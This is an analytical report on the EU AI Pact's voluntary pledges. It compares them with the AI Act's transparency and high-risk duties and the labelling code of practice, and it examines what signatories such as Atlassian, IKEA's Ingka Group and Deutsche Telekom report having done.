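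Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and readers should be able to find the responsible party's identity and contact details easily. A research centre can therefore publish an AI-assisted blog post without a label if it peer-reviews the post and takes responsibility for it, but an author who self-publishes an unreviewed AI-generated book on climate change must label it.

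Article 50(4) differs from the pledge in two small ways. It accepts "editorial control" as an alternative to human review, and it covers text that AI has manipulated as well as text that AI has generated. The first difference matters little, because the Commission expects editorial control to involve a substantive check too. The second could matter for a publisher that uses AI to rewrite articles by human authors.

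### The code of practice on marking and labelling

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content provides more practical detail, with one section for providers and one for deployers. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission concluded on 8 July that the code adequately covers the relevant parts of Article 50, and the board of member states' representatives endorsed that assessment the next day.

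The pledge mentions watermarks and metadata only as examples, so a developer could have kept the pledge with a single technique. The code generally requires several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, because no single technique is currently sufficient, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. Taking a screenshot can remove an image's metadata, for example, while a watermark in the image itself may survive. The EU has also created a set of icons that deployers may use as labels.

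The code is voluntary, like the Pact, but signing it has legal advantages. Authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may treat compliance as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that choose another method have to show that it works and may receive more requests for information. The European Commission also expects them to compare their measures with those in the code. Breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized firms).

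By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, with 103 signed up to the providers' section and 219 to the deployers' section (European Commission, 2026). The providers include Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, none of which was on the Pact's list in July. Amazon signed the Pact but is not on the code's list. Legal certainty about a duty that already applies was probably a stronger incentive for Anthropic, Meta and Mistral than the Pact's publicity.

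### Promises that go further than the law

A signatory that promises to label "AI generated content including" deep fakes appears to promise more than Article 50(4) requires. The European Commission does not consider an AI-generated image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or a video of mice arguing about cheese to be a deep fake, but the pledge would still require a label on both. The pledge also lacks Article 50(4)'s allowance for lighter disclosure in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, which keeps a label from spoiling, for example, a film with a digitally de-aged actor.

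A company could object that the pledge applies only where relevant to future obligations, and that it will never be required to label harmless cartoons. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the word "including" redundant. The AI Office probably chose the wording deliberately, because it used almost the same wording in the developers' pledge on labelling tools. In any case, the broad promise largely lapsed in August 2026, so signatories no longer have even a voluntary commitment to label such cartoons.

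Deployers can also pledge to tell people when they are interacting with AI. Article 50(1) puts the duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people know, unless it is obvious. A shop that buys a chatbot and hides the vendor's notice behind a human name and photograph would break its pledge even if the vendor had designed the system properly. The guidelines narrow this gap between the pledge and the Act by requiring providers to keep people informed however their customers use the system, but the main duty stays with the provider.

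The pledge on explanations would probably require the most additional work. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to an Annex III high-risk system that makes or supports decisions about them. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation if such a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. A signatory promises to provide the explanation without waiting for a request. An employer that rejects 5,000 applicants with the help of a CV-ranking tool would owe each of them an explanation, though it could argue that individual letters are not feasible. Unlike the explanation, the notice required by Article 26(11) would also go to applicants who are hired.

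The pledge to inform workers about "relevant" AI systems at work may also be broader than Article 26(7), which covers only high-risk systems. But the article requires employers to inform workers before using the system, and the pledge sets no such deadline.

### Duties missing from the pledges

A company could keep all 17 optional pledges and still have substantial work to do under the AI Act. The main omissions are:

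- **Prohibited practices (Article 5).** No pledge covers the bans. The Omnibus added AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material to the list. Providers can break the new ban even if they never intended such use, when it is foreseeable and reproducible and they lack reasonable safeguards. A watermark does not make such material lawful.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** Providers need documents that show how a high-risk system meets the requirements. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.
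- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** A developer can promise to tell deployers about a system's limitations, but none of the pledges commits it to making the system accurate or secure.
- **Conformity assessment and registration (Articles 43 and 49).** Providers must check that a high-risk system complies before they sell it, and register most Annex III systems. For most Annex III uses, they carry out the check themselves.
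- **Incident reporting (Article 73).** Providers must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. Under Article 26(5), deployers must also inform the provider and the authorities.
- **Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (Article 50(3)).** Deployers have to inform people exposed to these systems. The pledge on interaction with AI would not cover a camera that silently infers a shopper's mood.

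Some of these omissions are reasonable. A promise to make "best efforts" not to use banned AI would make no sense, and registering a product long before it is ready for sale would serve no purpose. The omission of accuracy, cybersecurity and technical documentation is harder to justify, because these take time. A developer that starts documenting a system only when the law applies may struggle to reconstruct decisions it made years earlier.

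The deployers' list also omits much of Article 26, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must also suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An employer that appointed a capable recruiter to oversee its CV-ranking tool would have made a start, but would still need procedures for each of these duties.

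### General-purpose models and the footnote

The footnote that leaves general-purpose AI models to codes of practice excludes only the models themselves, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. The chatbot is an AI system, so a company that sells one can still pledge to tell users they are dealing with AI, and Article 50 also applies to the chatbot.

Article 53 requires model providers to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that place it in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing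 operations. Providers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

This division suits the two legal regimes, but it is less clear in practice. A developer may find it easiest to build marking into the model, so that every product based on it inherits the marking. The European Commission encourages model providers to do this, even though Article 50 does not apply to models directly. If a signatory makes both the model and the chatbot, a watermark in the model could therefore fulfil the Pact's marking pledge, although the pledge covers only the chatbot.

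## What signatories report having done, and how far it can be checked

Most public information about how signatories have carried out their pledges comes from one stocktaking, which the Commission presented in Brussels on 15 December 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025), the AI Office had by then received 105 reports from more than 230 signatories. Most of the Pact's 3,265 members had made no pledges, so they had nothing to report.

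The Commission also described who the signatories are. Its page of totals, *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, includes the remaining figures that the announcement left out.

| | Share of signatories |
|---|---|
| Region | EU 63%, United States 23%, elsewhere 14% |
| Role | Provider and deployer 63%, deployer only 18%, provider only 14%, neither 5% |
| Sector | Software 37%, IT services 19%, cloud or telecoms 13%, industry or energy 12%, other 19% |

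About seven in ten signatories work in software, IT services, cloud or telecoms, and fewer than one in five use AI without also providing it. Many of the organisations that the high-risk rules will affect are employers, banks and public bodies that buy their AI from someone else. We may not learn much about these organisations from the signatories' experience.

### What the Commission's totals show

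The Commission reports that all signatories "have initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments. But at least 125 of them had not yet submitted a report, and the Commission does not explain how it knew what those companies had done. *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026) says only that all signatories "have committed to" the three actions, which every signatory did by signing. Lam attended the event for Jus Mundi, a legal research company that signed the pledges.

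Even if the Commission's version is right, its standard is easy to meet, because a company that has held one meeting about its AI inventory has initiated a process. The Commission does not say how many signatories had adopted a strategy or finished mapping their AI systems.

The gap between 105 reports and 230 signatories is mostly due to timing. Companies report twelve months after the AI Office publishes their commitments, and many joined during 2025. The first 115 signatories are a fairer test because their reports were due by the event. If each company filed one report, at least ten of the 115 had not filed, so the group's response rate was at most 91%, and lower if some of the 105 reports came from companies that joined slightly later. That is still respectable for a voluntary scheme with no penalties.

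Almost every company in that stocktaking should have reported by December 2026. Neither the achievements page nor the European Commission's main page on the Pact gives a newer total.

The European Commission saw the strongest progress on AI literacy, where companies had run awareness campaigns, tailored training to different staff and written guidelines for everyday use. Many had adapted processes they already used for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and some larger companies had shared tools and expertise with smaller ones. Lam adds that companies found they needed people from several disciplines to map their AI systems properly.

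Lam reports that participants at the event also discussed training as a way to get more out of AI, citing London School of Economics research in which employees saved about five hours a week with AI tools alone and eleven hours with tools and training. Those savings are a good reason for a company to train its staff, but a recruiter who saves time may still not notice that a CV-ranking tool disadvantages some candidates.

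Signatories said they wanted standards and guidance to arrive on time, struggled to understand how the AI Act interacts with other laws, and found that awareness of the Act was still low inside and outside their organisations. They also worried about balancing innovation with compliance, and about how regulators would treat future AI technology.

### More than half did more, but more of what?

The Commission has made three different claims about the "more than half" of signatories that went further than the core commitments. At the launch, the European Commission (2024) said that they had "committed to additional pledges", such as human oversight, risk mitigation and the labelling of deepfakes. In December 2025 it said that more than half had gone "beyond their commitments", and named the same three subjects. On the achievements page, published for the same anniversary, it instead said that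 more than half had contributed to literacy resources, supported small firms and adapted existing tools.

The third version is hard to accept as written. The Commission's collection of AI literacy practices had a little over 40 entries in November 2025, so at most about a fifth of signatories had contributed one. Other companies may have offered free training or helped start-ups, but the Commission does not break the figure down. A company that adapts its GDPR procedures to the AI Act is preparing to comply with the Act, which it had already promised to do.

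The most likely explanation is that more than half of signatories chose at least one optional pledge, and later summaries reported those pledges as things already done. The main AI Pact page supports this reading, since it still says that over half "have pledged" additional commitments.

### Atlassian's five pledges

Company reports give more detail. Atlassian, which makes Jira and Trello, signed in September 2024 and chose two optional pledges in addition to the core three. Its 2025 report, *From Pledges to Practice*, covers all five pledges.

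| Pledge | What Atlassian reports doing | Evidence it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Governance strategy | Reviews the risks and benefits of AI products, purchases and internal uses | Over 175 reviews; a public template |
| High-risk mapping | Requires a review before teams can use AI models; bars customers from high-risk uses | A public use policy; no list or count of systems |
| AI literacy | Runs an "AI School" at three levels and a separate course on AI risks | About 90% of AI School participants say they understand AI better; no attendance figures |
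| Informing deployers | Publishes the purpose, limitations, model suppliers and data handling of its AI features | Public documents, guides and courses |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Marks AI features with icons, a coloured border and a footer | Visible in the products |

Atlassian's 175 reviews are the most substantial figure in its report. Teams use the same form whether they are building a product, buying software or using AI internally, and a working group checks each review. Atlassian first asked as many teams as possible to complete a review, then concentrated on the most important uses. It does not give its total number of AI uses, so outsiders cannot tell what share was reviewed, and it does not say how many projects it changed or stopped as a result. Its announcement of the report refers to "hundreds of internal reviews", which overstates the figure of 175 unless it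 includes other kinds of review.

Atlassian interpreted the mapping pledge mainly as a promise to avoid high-risk AI. If a review suggests that a project could be high-risk, staff work with the team to redesign it. Atlassian bars customers from using its products for high-impact decisions, and the software refuses requests that clearly break this rule. This is sensible as long as Atlassian's marketing does not encourage the banned uses. But the pledge was to map systems, and Atlassian says only that its AI "typically" raises no high-risk concerns, without saying whether it found exceptions.

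Atlassian acknowledges that some users don't realise why their requests are blocked, and try rewording them or contact customer support. It concludes that organisations using AI still do not understand what counts as high-risk.

On literacy, the 90% figure measures what participants thought of the course, and Atlassian gives no test results. The AI School mostly teaches engineers, designers and product managers to build with AI. The separate course on risks, open to any employee who uses AI, is closer to the subject of the pledge, but Atlassian gives no completion figures for it.

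The two optional pledges are the easiest to check. Anyone can read Atlassian's product disclosures or open its chatbot and see the footer, which the company changed from "Powered by AI. Content quality may vary." to "Uses AI. Verify results." Atlassian admits that some customers could not find the disclosures when they needed them, and expects users to start ignoring AI notices as they multiply. Governance, mapping and staff training, which every signatory commits to, are the hardest for outsiders to verify because they happen inside the company.

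It is also unclear how much of this work Atlassian did because of the Pact. It published the principles behind its reviews in 2023, a year before it signed. Atlassian says signing prompted it to look closely at "ongoing" programmes, which is a modest effect.

### Two less detailed accounts

Ingka Group, the largest IKEA retailer, has published less about its pledges but gives a target that outsiders can track. According to Ingka Group's *IKEA featured in European Commission’s Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), over 4,000 employees had taken basic AI courses by November 2025, and it aimed to train about 70,000 by the end of 2026. The company had reached about 6% of its target nine months after the AI Act's literacy duty began to apply. One 30-minute course covers key terms, ethics, prohibited uses and how to evaluate AI output. Employees must complete it before using the more advanced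 AI tools, but everyone can use Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

Deutsche Telekom's web page on the AI Act lists the three core commitments and describes the company's procedures. Telekom says it checked all its AI applications in the EU for prohibited uses and found no sign of any, but none of the pledges covers this check. The company has offered AI training since 2018 and included ethics in its technology assessments since 2020, so both predate the Pact. It gives no figures for high-risk systems or trained staff.

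### What the AI Office publishes

Signatories agreed that the AI Office could publish the commitments they chose, but the list on the main AI Pact page contains only company names, so readers cannot tell how many pledges each company signed. The same page links to a video of testimonials. Ingka expected the AI Office to present an "implementation report" in December 2025, but the overview linked in the Commission's announcement contains only totals, with no company names.

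The AI Office has published more about literacy. It surveyed signatories about their training and released the first results in February 2025. The April edition of its *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) contained 28 practices. Companies described 14 as fully implemented, 13 as partly implemented and one as planned. Nineteen of the practices came from organisations with at least 250 employees. The European Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* later expanded the collection to more than 40 examples, including some from the public sector, and added a summary analysis produced with ARISA, an EU-funded skills project.

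In each entry in the April edition, a named company describes whom it trains, how it adapts the training and what effect this has had. AI & Partners, a small Dutch firm, calls the impact of its programme "substantial" and lists the ways it measures this, but gives no measurements. The European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) warns that publication does not imply "endorsement or evaluation", and that copying a practice does not guarantee compliance with the law.

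In these accounts, neither the Commission nor the companies cite an independent assessment of whether signatories kept their pledges. The Commission also does not say that it checked the 105 reports, so its progress figures are best read as a summary of what companies said about themselves.

A simple outside check would be possible if the AI Office published each company's chosen pledges and report. Customers and journalists could then compare these with the company's products and ask about the gaps. A common form with a few numbers, such as the share of AI systems mapped and the share of relevant staff trained, would also let them compare companies with each other.

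### Feedback into the 2026 amendments

Signatories also used their reports to comment on the law. The European Commission says they gave "targeted feedback" on compliance and its costs, and that this contributed to its proposal for the Digital Omnibus. The Commission does not say which amendments the feedback influenced.

There is a good case for listening to these companies, because they had tried to apply the Act before most others and knew where it was unclear and what it cost. Ingka Group, which also took part in the Omnibus consultations, says its comments focused on "operational clarity, risk-based simplifications" and support for responsible AI use. Many such requests would make the law easier to follow without weakening it. Workday, a signatory that sells personnel software, asked for better guidance on which systems are high-risk, which would help job applicants as well as vendors.

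The objection is that companies were helping to loosen rules that would soon bind them. In the same statement, Workday commented on how strict the rules should be, asking for watermarking requirements to stay "risk-based and proportionate". Companies have good reason to report the costs of regulation in detail, but the benefits go largely to other people, such as rejected job applicants, who file no reports under the Pact. *One year of the AI Act*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, describes civil society groups as "generally lukewarm" about the final law. These groups could join the Pact's open network and respond to public consultations, but the pledge reports gave companies an additional channel to the AI Office.

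This probably mattered more for some amendments than for others. Technical standards were late regardless of what signatories said, so the high-risk rules might well have been postponed without the Pact. The literacy amendment is more awkward for the Commission, because its stocktaking found "strong progress" on literacy among signatories, yet the EU then softened the duty, partly because of compliance costs for smaller firms. Signatories can have made progress while smaller firms found the duty too expensive, since volunteers with large training budgets are not typical companies. If so, the Pact provided weak evidence about the firms that the amendment was meant to help, and without the underlying reports outsiders cannot check the costs that signatories claimed.

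The EU now has a more balanced channel for such advice in the AI Act Advisory Forum, which includes both companies and civil society. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Forum's members elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company that has signed the Pact's pledges.
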